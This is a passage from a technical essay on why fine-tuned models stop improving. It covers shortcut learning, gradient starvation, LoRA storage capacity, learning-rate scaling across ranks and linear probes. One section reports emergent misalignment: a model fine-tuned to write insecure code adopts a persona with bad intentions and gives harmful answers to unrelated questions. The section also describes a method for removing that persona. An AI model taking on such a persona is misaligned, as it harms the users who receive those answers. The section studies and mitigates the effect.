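Each ordinary scan now pushes with a strength of 0.1 and each counterexample with 0.9. These pushes cancel for the mark but add up for a core feature that is right on every scan. Averaged over all scans, the push towards the core feature is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and half of it comes from the counterexamples. For a shortcut that is right on a share q of the examples, the remaining push towards the core feature is 2q(1 − q).

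| Shortcut is right on | Margin where it settles | Push towards the core feature | Share of the starting push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.375 | 75% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.18 | 36% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.020 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

Gradient starvation is therefore strong only when the shortcut is nearly perfect. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the core feature still gets more than a third of its original gradient. If the core feature were as easy to learn as the mark, the model would learn it soon afterwards, and accuracy would rise past 90%.

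A lasting plateau at 90% needs a further cause. The core feature may be so slow to learn that even a fairly large gradient makes little progress within the training budget. Or the model may memorise the counterexamples. A large network can recognise an individual scan by an irrelevant detail, such as a scratch, and label it correctly. That scan then stops contributing to the gradient too, and the training loss approaches zero even though the model has not learned to detect fractures.

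### How predictive and how available a feature is

A feature is predictive if it usually indicates the right label, and available if the model can learn it easily. The mark and the fracture could be equally predictive, but a bright mark in a fixed place is much easier to learn than a thin line that may appear anywhere in the bone.

A linear model with two features shows the size of this effect. The shortcut is +1 or −1, the core feature is +0.1 or −0.1, and both always match the sign of the correct label. The weights start at zero, and gradient descent moves each in proportion to the size of its feature. Each feature contributes its size times its weight to the margin, so the shortcut's contribution grows 100 times as fast as the core feature's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the margin reaches 5 after about 1,500 steps, and the core feature supplies only 0.05 of it. Without the shortcut in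 the data, the core feature would contribute 0.63 after the same number of steps. The core feature is hard to learn even on its own, and the shortcut reduces what the model learns about it by a factor of about 13.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measure availability with a table K, called the neural tangent kernel. It has a row and a column for every training example, and each entry gives the effect of a small gradient step on one example on the model's output for another. For any way g of labelling the examples with +1 and −1, the availability is

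A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Availability is high when steps on examples with the same label reinforce each other. In the linear example, with all combinations of the two features equally common, it is about 1.00 for the shortcut and 0.01 for the core feature.

Their theory also covers what remains after training has finished. In a linear network trained with squared error, they suppose that the examples form clusters whose centres μ_k lie at right angles to each other. The weight on the direction of cluster k then has the size

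w_k = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (v + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 45% of the data each, where the shortcut holds, and two clusters of counterexamples with 5% each, all with centres at distance 1. If v = 0.5, the weights are 0.47 for the large clusters and 0.09 for the small ones. If v = 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. The fully trained model still leans on the shortcut, then, but only if the examples within each cluster vary a lot.

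Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a model's margins widen, whereas squared error does not. Earlier work had blamed shortcuts mainly on this property of cross-entropy, and *Gradient Starvation* proposes limiting its effect by replacing weight decay with a penalty on large outputs. Lim and colleagues prove that as this penalty grows, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one that squared error gives, which can still favour the shortcut.

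Their experiments on photographs provide only modest support. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds are mostly pasted onto water backgrounds and land birds onto land. The shortcut labels were more available than the true ones by 0.015, less than the reported spread of 0.045. The researchers had constructed the shortcut labels from the model's mistakes, and these differ from the true labels on only about 1.3% of the training images. Each measurement used 500 images, so the comparison depended on six or seven of them. On coloured handwritten digits, where a smaller network could use colour as a shortcut, the gap was much clearer, at 0.098 with a spread of 0.013.

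A test on dogs and cats is more relevant to fine-tuning. In the training photographs, 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark, so colour could serve as a shortcut. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the shortcut was more available than the true labels, and the network relied on it. For one pretrained on ImageNet, the true labels were more available throughout training, and the network relied mostly on them. The data had the same correlation in both cases, so the difference came from pretraining. This is close to the best case, because ImageNet contains many labelled dogs and cats. Pretraining may not give the same protection when a model is fine-tuned on an unfamiliar kind of scan.

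### Shortcuts and the loss of core features

A shortcut can also make a model lose core features or stop using them. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, examined where in a network this happens. They used Waterbirds, CIFAR-10 photographs with a small handwritten digit blended into one corner, and CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender. They trained four kinds of image network, both from scratch and from ImageNet-pretrained parameters.

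In the skewed training sets, either 15 of every 16 images or 127 of every 128 were altered so that the shortcut gave the right label. The rest had a random digit or background or, in CelebA, an even mix of genders. The table shows the fine-tuned networks' percentage error rates on test images where the shortcut was uninformative. The digits were the more visible of two versions.

| Network | CIFAR-10, no skew | 15/16 | 127/128 | Waterbirds, no skew | 15/16 | 127/128 |
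|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 3.4 | 8.6 | 17.5 | 2.0 | 9.4 | 19.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3 | 11.5 | 25.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 18.2 |
| VGG-11 | 7.2 | 26.3 | 52.4 | 2.5 | 10.7 | 25.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9 | 5.1 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 10.9 |

Errors roughly doubled or more when counterexamples became rarer, as starvation predicts. But a network that relied only on the digit would get about 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong, and most of these networks made far fewer errors, even at the stronger skew. They combined the shortcut with what they had learned about the objects.

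To find where the damage occurred, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained pairs of networks side by side. In one version, the early blocks learned from skewed data while the later blocks, built on top of them, learned from clean data. If this network still did worse than one trained entirely on clean data, its early blocks had failed to pass on core features, which the researchers call core-feature forgetting. In the reverse version, the early blocks learned from clean data and the later ones from skewed data. The improvement over a network trained entirely on skewed data measures how much the latter's early blocks had encoded the shortcut.

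Shallower layers generally encoded the shortcut, and deeper layers forgot core features. In DeiT-Ti, a small transformer for images, about 80% of the encoding of the digits arose in the second and third blocks, and 81% of the forgetting arose in the final layer. The position of the encoding varied with the shortcut. On CelebA, where the shortcut was gender, 59% to 65% of the encoding arose in the fifth block, presumably because recognising gender takes more layers of processing than recognising a digit in a fixed corner.

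The final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting at the stronger skew, across all networks and the three datasets. That layer only turns finished features into an answer, so most of the "forgetting" happened because the classifier stopped using core features that were still there. For DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10, the earlier blocks accounted for about 20% of the 14-point rise in error, so a clean final layer on top of the skewed blocks would give an error of about 6%, compared with 17.5% for the skewed network. Training a new final layer can't repair the rest of the loss, which arises in the earlier layers.

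Shortcut learning and forgetting can thus work together. Once the shortcut reduces the loss, the core feature gets little gradient, and the network can become worse at using it. Weight decay could contribute, since the gradient is too small to offset the shrinking of the feature's weights. But the study doesn't show that these steps happen in this order. It compares finished networks, and it measures forgetting against a matching network trained on clean data, not against the same network earlier in training. A network that never learned a core feature would therefore score the same as one that learned it and lost it.

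### Shortcuts in fine-tuned language models

The best-known language shortcuts come from natural language inference, in which a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers wrote most of the hypotheses, and they often wrote a contradiction by adding a word such as "never" or "no". In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artefacts. A classifier given only the hypothesis can do better than guessing, although the task makes no sense without the premise. This cue-only baseline shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not whether a model given the whole input relies on it.

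Counterexamples can show that a model relies on a shortcut. "The dog chased the cat" does not entail "The cat chased the dog", but the two sentences share every word. A model that has learned to treat word overlap as a sign of entailment will get this pair wrong. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS from pairs with high overlap, and fine-tuned models did badly on it. In a recent replication, BERT scored about 84% on MNLI, the dataset it was fine-tuned on, and 52% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, scored 74% on HANS.

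The replication, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), automated the search for such cues. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. Statistical tests then keep the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. For MNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to ten, including word overlap and negation.

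The next steps test whether a trained classifier uses each cue. The first uses counterexamples, where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong, to check whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often. A language model then edits sentences to remove the cue while keeping the correct label the same. If the classifier's probability for the cue's usual label falls, the classifier was probably relying on the cue. Removing word overlap lowered BERT's probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on the definition of overlap. By this test, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six.

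The tenth cue pairs a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction are ten times higher when the cue is present, but the test did not show that either model relied on it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not become a shortcut in the model. That is true in principle, but this cue is weak evidence for it. Removing the cue lowered the reported probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some of the confirmed cues did. The cue also occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect a real effect.

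On film reviews, the tests confirmed none of the 13 cues examined as shortcuts. The cues were mostly words that express sentiment, such as "excellent" and "stupid". An edit that removes one of these words but keeps a review positive must leave or insert other positive words, so the result shows that BERT does not depend on particular words but gives little evidence of how it judges sentiment. More generally, an edit may change something besides the cue, and the researchers often removed several cues at once when they occurred together, so the measured effects are upper limits for each cue.

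Reducing BERT's reliance on the MNLI cues raised its HANS score by up to 12.6 points, while its MNLI accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. The shortcuts had therefore been limiting performance on unfamiliar pairs but not on familiar ones, so MNLI accuracy alone would not have revealed their effect.

Retraining only the final layer gave mixed results, as expected from the localisation study. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of religion, race or sexuality often go with toxic language, it raised BERT's accuracy on the worst-scoring group from 59% to 72%. The activations evidently still contained the information needed for a better answer. On MNLI, it lowered BERT's score by 3.4 points without making the model more robust, so the earlier layers may not have represented the core features in a usable form.

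### Length and source as cues for fake news

Testing a model on a second dataset for the same task can expose shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, to recognise fake news in Urdu. In the first dataset, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. In the second, both kinds averaged about 165. The model trained on the first dataset was 93% accurate on held-out articles from that dataset but only 50.1% accurate on the second, because it called 99.7% of the articles there fake. A model trained on the second dataset was 77% accurate on the first.

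A rule that long articles are fake would produce this result, but Haroon's direct test of the rule is inconclusive. Training and testing on articles cut to 50 words lowered the first dataset's score by only 0.7 points. Length may have mattered little, but the cut also left much of the length cue in place, because many real articles are shorter than 50 words and most long articles are fake. A better test would be to cut the second dataset's articles to 35 words. If the model then classified them as real, length would be the cue; otherwise, the model must be responding to some other difference between the datasets.

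Two English datasets had a different problem. In one, ISOT, every real article comes from Reuters and the fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 100% on ISOT, which suggests that recognising the publisher is enough to tell its real articles from its fake ones. XLM-RoBERTa scored 100% too after training on ISOT, but only 50.1% on the other dataset. Training on the other dataset and testing on ISOT gave 50%. Haroon suspects that article length also contributed to this second result, since fake articles in the other dataset averaged 893 words and real ones 679. But the model received only the first 256 tokens of each article, so it could hardly have used that difference.

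Failure on a second dataset shows that something the model learned did not carry over, but it doesn't identify the cue. A change of topic or writing style could lower the score even if the model uses no shortcut.

### Misbehaviour from insecure code as a shortcut

A language model can also learn a shortcut in how it writes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as shortcut learning. The task is to write insecure code, but every example is also consistent with a writer who has bad intentions. Adopting this persona makes all the training answers more likely, and the data contains no counterexamples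 that separate the persona from the task. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as teaching material, the model did not develop the broad misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the implied intention mattered and not just the code.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a method called GRASP to remove the persona without knowing in advance what it is. They assume that every example pushes the weights in the same direction towards the persona, while the many parts of the task push in different directions. Suppose the persona and the task make contributions of equal total size, and the task's is spread evenly over 25 unrelated directions. Then the task has a strength of only 0.2 in each direction, against 1 for the persona, and the strongest direction in the overall weight change will be close to the persona's. GRASP has three steps:

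1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way with a LoRA adapter.
2. In each weight matrix that the adapter changes, find the strongest direction of the change, described by two unit vectors u and v.
3. Discard the adapter and train a new one, removing from every gradient g its component along that direction: g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

The pretrained model keeps whatever it already had along that direction, and fine-tuning can add little to it.

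In the insecure-code experiment, a model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions after ordinary fine-tuning, or 4.0% once the researchers excluded incoherent answers. The difference suggests that most of the first figure reflects garbled output rather than a coherent persona. With GRASP, both figures were zero. The target score, the share of programs with security flaws, was 39.9% before any fine-tuning, 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 92.3% with GRASP. Removing the persona did not raise this score, so the persona was not limiting performance on the target task.

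A third experiment hinted at the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, written mostly by people with right-leaning views. GRASP reduced the rightward drift in the model's answers on other political topics by more than half. A judge model rated the original model's financial advice 1.69 out of 5, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP. Most of the decline must therefore have had another cause, perhaps the casual style of the posts.

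GRASP works only if the shortcut dominates the weight change, but other evidence suggests that shortcuts lie in the weaker directions of that change. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned all the parameters of three language models on four classification tasks, then kept only the strongest 5% to 20% of the directions in each weight change. At the best setting for each combination of model and task, this reduced the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and those that did not by 23% to 68%, while lowering accuracy by less than two points.

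The two results need not conflict. The misaligned persona fits every training example, while word overlap and similar cues fit only some of them, so these cues could contribute less strongly and less consistently to the weight change. LoRA also restricts the update to a few directions from the start. But as Sun and Troitskii acknowledge, part of the improvement may occur because discarding most of the weight change moves a model back towards its pretrained state. We can't yet assume that a shortcut will lie in a particular part of the weight change.

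### High and low plateaus

In-distribution accuracy is weak evidence of whether a shortcut caused a plateau. If a shortcut holds for 99% of the examples, accuracy levels off near 99%, which looks like success until the model is tested on different data. If it holds for 75%, a model that relies on it levels off near 75%, which looks more like a difficult task or a weak model. At 75%, the gradient for the core feature is still large, so accuracy stays there only if the model is slow to learn that feature.

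A weak shortcut may not depend on the input. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without pretraining on a version of Waterbirds with birds 40% smaller than usual. The model first classified every bird as a land bird, which is right for about 78% of the training images, and only later relied on the background, which is right for 95%. Stopping training at the first stage would have produced a model with respectable accuracy that had not learned to distinguish either birds or backgrounds.

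Splitting the test items by whether the suspected cue is right helps to show if a model relies on it or has some other problem. Suppose two models both score 90% on a test where the cue is right for 90% of the items. The first scores 98% where the cue is right and 18% where it is wrong, while the second scores 90% on both groups. The first model is relying on the cue, and the second has some other problem. A random test set of 200 items would contain only about 20 items where the cue is wrong, so it is often worth collecting more of them.

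The same fine-tuned model can plateau at a high score on one test and a very low score on another. Sun and Troitskii added a marker to the start of every negative film review in a training set and to none of the positive ones. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on this set, then tested it on reviews where the marker was equally common in both groups. The model classified about 87% of these test reviews correctly before fine-tuning and about 51% afterwards, which is almost exactly what it would score by using only the marker. On reviews marked like the training set, using only the marker would give a perfect score.

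The drop from 87% to 51% could happen without the model losing its ability to judge sentiment. Suppose the wording of a review contributes 2 to the margin, as it did before fine-tuning, and the marker now contributes 5. The model then follows the marker whenever the two conflict. Sun and Troitskii found that shrinking the weight change towards zero restored the accuracy, but this would happen whether or not the model had lost that ability, because it brings back the original model. A linear probe for sentiment, tested on reviews where the marker was uninformative, would be a better test of what the fine-tuned model still represents.

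## How much new information fine-tuning can store

A fine-tuned model may also stop improving because its trainable parameters cannot store any more of the information in the examples. This is most plausible with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and freezes the rest of the model. Researchers have measured how many bits an adapter can hold, and we can compare that figure with a rough estimate of the information in a dataset.

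### How a LoRA adapter works

A weight matrix W turns d_in input numbers into d_out output numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

A is an r × d_in matrix and B is a d_out × r matrix, where r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those into a change in the output. B usually starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

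The adapter for this matrix has r(d_in + d_out) parameters. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many.

An adapter's total parameter count is the sum over the matrices it adapts. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers. Each layer has four 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and three 4,096 × 11,008 MLP matrices, which process each token separately. A rank-1 adapter on all of them has 32 × (4 × 8,192 + 3 × 15,104), or about 2.5 million, parameters, and a rank-16 adapter has about 40 million.

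### Measuring storage in bits

If a model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), a standard compression method can use the model to encode x in about −log₂ p(x) bits. The better the model remembers x, the shorter the code. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A random token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and the number of stored bits is

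m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

If training raises the probability of every correct token to one half, the code length falls to 64 bits, and the model has stored 640 bits.

The method comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*. They used random data because a model can shorten the code for an ordinary sentence either by storing that sentence or by getting better at the language. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, within a sequence or across sequences, so a shorter code must come from storage. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences that the models had never seen and measured under 0.25 bits of storage per sequence.

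The table gives their results in bits per trainable parameter for a small language model with 2.2 million parameters.

| What they trained | Parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
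| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |

The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. The MLP adapter stored about 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter of nearly equal size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, it stored more than four times as much, but the attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate, so better settings might narrow the gap.

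All these figures were still rising when training ended. The last doubling of training time added 2% to 4% for most configurations and 6% to 7% for the rank-1 and attention adapters. More data made less difference. The MLP adapter stored 109,000 bits after training on 436 sequences and 121,000 after training on four times as many.

On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and this figure was also still rising. The number varies between setups. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to small transformers learning random labels and estimated their capacity at only about 0.78 bits per parameter.

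How much an adapter can store is also separate from the quality of the pretrained representation, which the next section covers. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapters to a frozen network with random weights. Once they let training adjust the overall scale of the network's outputs, most of the adapters stored slightly more than they did on the pretrained model. An adapter can therefore store a lot of new information even on a model that is useless for the task.

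### What happens when an adapter fills up

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, tested whether limited storage affects training on ordinary fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on a large collection of instructions and on worked reasoning problems. They used LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 as well as full fine-tuning, and tried a range of learning rates for each.

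At high ranks, LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve, with the loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank adapters followed this curve at first and then left it, sooner at lower ranks. After that, their loss kept falling more slowly and showed no distinct floor.

So a curve that goes completely flat after a few hundred steps doesn't look much like an adapter running out of capacity. This evidence is limited because one epoch may be too short for a floor to appear, and because each plotted curve shows the lowest loss across learning rates at each step, so it may not match any single run.

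Improvement may slow gradually when a model is fine-tuned on ordinary text, because the model can lose some details and still keep the patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained models from scratch on more text than the models could memorise, the models stored less about individual examples and began to generalise. An adapter that has reached its capacity might do the same, and the limit would then worsen its training loss more than its score on new examples.

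### Comparing an adapter with a dataset

Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model holds about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, at 2 bits per parameter. They regard this as a lower bound, although they did not measure an adapter on a model that large.

The information in a dataset is harder to measure. One upper limit is the total loss during the first epoch, which is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this is usually about 1 bit per token. At that rate, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each contain at most about 500,000 bits.

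| Training data | Bits, at most | Share of rank-16 storage | Share of rank-1 storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers of 500 tokens | 0.5 million | 0.6% | 10% |
| 100,000 answers of 500 tokens | 50 million | 63% | 10 times too much |
| 1,000,000 answers of 500 tokens | 500 million | 6 times too much | 100 times too much |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 problems with 32 samples each | 0.32 million | 0.4% | 6% |

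The conclusion in the first row would hold even if the estimate of 1 bit per token were badly wrong. If the 1,000 answers were random strings from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they would carry 15 bits per token, or 7.5 million bits in total. That is less than a tenth of what the rank-16 adapter can hold, though more than the rank-1 adapter can. The estimates also assume the model memorises every answer word for word, and learning the task should take less capacity.

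The last row is for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and learns from a score for each one. A score that is only right or wrong supplies at most one bit. Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each, which gives the 320,000 bits, and found that rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. The one-bit limit applies to the usual policy-gradient methods, but other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more from each attempt.

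In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters (26 bytes), raising Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the GSM8K word problems from 76% to 91%. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, so much of the gain may depend on details of the test such as the answer format. With supervised fine-tuning, 13 parameters reached only 83% and 120 parameters 84%. The researchers suggest that supervised training makes the model store every detail of the example solutions, including irrelevant ones. Storage could well be the limit for adapters this small, but even a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a model of this size has millions of parameters.

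Limited storage can therefore explain an early plateau when the adapter is small and the dataset is large or full of unpredictable facts, such as a product catalogue with hundreds of thousands of entries. If storage is the cause, the model should also have trouble fitting its training examples. If it fits them almost perfectly and the held-out score is still flat, the adapter had enough capacity for them. When a rank-16 adapter stalls on a few thousand ordinary answers, storage is almost certainly not the cause. Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model provides even more capacity, about 27 billion bits at 3.95 bits per parameter, though new information may displace some of what the model already knew.

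### Failing to memorise with room to spare

An adapter can have enough room for a fact and still fail to learn it. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on a simple reading task and hid 36 random eight-digit identifiers among the training examples. Each identifier carries 26.4 bits, for a total of about 950 bits, and an adapter of that size should hold millions. Yet after three epochs it had stored only 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the dataset, compared with 18.9 bits for one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits for one that appeared sixteen times.

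The capacity measurements used far more repetition than this. In one of the Qwen2.5-0.5B runs, the adapter was trained on each random sequence about 320 times. Someone who trains for two or three epochs may see recall of rare facts level off long before the adapter is full, and raising the rank may not be the right fix.

The same problem affects studies that use stored facts to measure capacity. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught two eight-billion-parameter models made-up phone numbers and false facts such as "Paris is in Italy". They used ranks from 2 to 1,024 and between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of facts. At any rank, accuracy fell as the number of facts grew, and it fell sooner at lower ranks, which shows that the saturation point depends on rank.

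But that point is far below the limit in bits. Even if all 20,000 tokens were random, they would carry about 340,000 bits with Llama 3.1's vocabulary. A rank-2 adapter on all of that model's layers has more than 5 million parameters, enough for about 10 million bits. Another of their experiments also suggests that something besides storage was limiting the adapter. A single adapter saturated on a phone book of 64,000 tokens, but several small adapters with the same total number of parameters stayed accurate when each learned one part of the book. The researchers always switched on the right adapter for each question, which made the task easier, but the total number of parameters still can't have limited the single adapter.

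Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, provide even stronger evidence. They trained adapters to recite a long text and found that the reduction in loss followed a power law:

reduction in loss = C · r^a · ℓ^(−b) + c

Here ℓ is the length of the text, and C, a, b and c are fitted constants. The average loss could be close to zero while the model still recited the text badly, because one wrong token can derail everything after it. A few "stubborn" tokens stayed below a probability of 0.5 even at high ranks. (Above 0.5, a token is certain to be the model's first choice.)

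With ordinary training on random text, Qwen3-8B reproduced 39.8% of the tokens with a rank-32 adapter, 40.2% at rank 64 and 40.0% at rank 128. When training concentrated on tokens whose predicted probability was still below 0.5, one version of the method raised these figures to 56.1%, 91.1% and 100%. The rank-128 adapter therefore had enough capacity for the whole text, but the ordinary loss directed too much of the training at tokens the model had already learned.

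### When a higher rank changes nothing

In some studies, raising the rank makes almost no difference. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 5,000 examples from two of their customer tasks. Raising the rank from 8 to 64 lowered the held-out loss by 0.006 to 0.010, and raising it from 64 to 128 raised or lowered the loss by less than 0.001. Fresh examples still lowered the loss at rank 64, as described earlier, so a lack of examples was limiting improvement, rather than a lack of parameters.

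In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026) adapted an image model to find man-made objects in sonar scans of the seabed. They measured average precision, which is close to 1 when a model finds the rare targets with few false alarms. It was 0.686 with LoRA at rank 4, 0.679 at rank 64 and 0.698 with full fine-tuning, differences within the variation between runs. Only rank 2 was clearly lower, at 0.623.

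A lack of storage capacity can't explain even the drop at rank 2. The training set had 336,298 images, of which only 2,791 showed targets, so a list of all the labels would take about 23,000 bits. The rank-2 adapter had roughly 390,000 parameters, all in attention layers. If it stored 0.53 bits per parameter, the rate Tan and colleagues measured for attention adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it could hold about 200,000 bits. Rank also limits how many independent directions an update can use, so rank 2 may have allowed too few, or the training settings may have suited it badly.

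### Why the learning rate has to change with the rank

Changing the rank can also change the size of each training step, so when a sweep uses one learning rate, differences between ranks may come from how well that learning rate suits each rank. The product BA is a sum of r terms, one for each column of B and the matching row of A, and at the start of training each term contributes about the same amount on average. If BA is multiplied by α/r with α fixed, the result is proportional to the average of these terms, and the first step is about the same size at every rank. If the multiplier is constant, the terms add up, and the step is larger at higher ranks.

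Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out the consequences for adapters that start with a random A and B at zero. For a simplified version of the Adam optimiser, they found that the best learning rate η scales as

η ∝ 1/√(s·r·n)

where s is the multiplier and n is the width of the layer. With a constant s, four times the rank needs half the learning rate, and going from rank 4 to rank 256 needs one eighth. With s = α/r, the rank cancels out. Their experiments matched both predictions. Thinking Machines Lab, which used α/r, also found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

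With a constant multiplier, a learning rate that suits rank 8 may be too high for rank 128, so the larger adapter does worse and its extra capacity seems useless. If the rate is tuned for rank 128 instead, the rank-8 adapter may learn too slowly and seem to lack storage. The α/r scaling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a high-rank adapter with α = 256 scored 76.57% on GSM8K, and one with α = 16 scored 76.12% at five times the learning rate.

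The wrong learning rate can lower a model's score far more than the wrong rank. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on mathematics problems with a rank-128 adapter. It scored 9.1% at a learning rate of 0.00002, 20.5% at 0.00063 and 1.5% at 0.0036. Of the 64 LoRA papers they surveyed, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for several LoRA variants, the best scores were within about two points of each other.

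Retuning the learning rate can even change how an effect varies with rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a case in which a model picks up a trait, such as a preference for cats, from number sequences generated by another model with that trait. An earlier study had found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the peak disappeared, and the effect weakened steadily from rank 1 to rank 256.

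O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the learning rate fixed in their rank sweep. They used α/r scaling, so the resulting error is probably small, but the gains they measured above rank 64 were also tiny, and a different learning rate could turn them into losses.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same rate puts at least one at a disadvantage. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some of their experiments, and the size of this gap did not depend on the rank. If a LoRA run stalls at a higher loss than full fine-tuning reaches, and raising the rank doesn't help, a smaller batch may.

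## What the pretrained representation lets fine-tuning learn

An adapter can store about as many bits on a random network as on a pretrained one, but stored answers don't help with new questions. To answer those, the model has to compute the answer from the input, and what it can easily compute depends on its representation. A model with enough parameters to fit its training examples can therefore still stop improving on held-out ones.

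Suppose a representation contains two activations, a₁ and a₂, each equally often +1 or −1, and the correct label is their product. If pretraining had discarded a₂, no classifier could do better than guessing, because the task needs both. If the representation keeps both, they determine the label, but a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right. Fine-tuning the whole network could build the product as a new feature, but gradient descent may be slow to find it. If the output weights start at zero, the average gradient for every weight is also zero, because neither activation predicts the label on its own. Training then depends on chance imbalances in the batches to get started.

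### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the model's frozen activations and g turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b. In the example above, a probe for the label would fail, while a slightly more complex classifier would succeed, so a failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is missing. Presence alone is also a low bar, since the raw input already contains everything that the representation could. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes between information being present, being readable by a linear classifier, and needing a more complex decoder.

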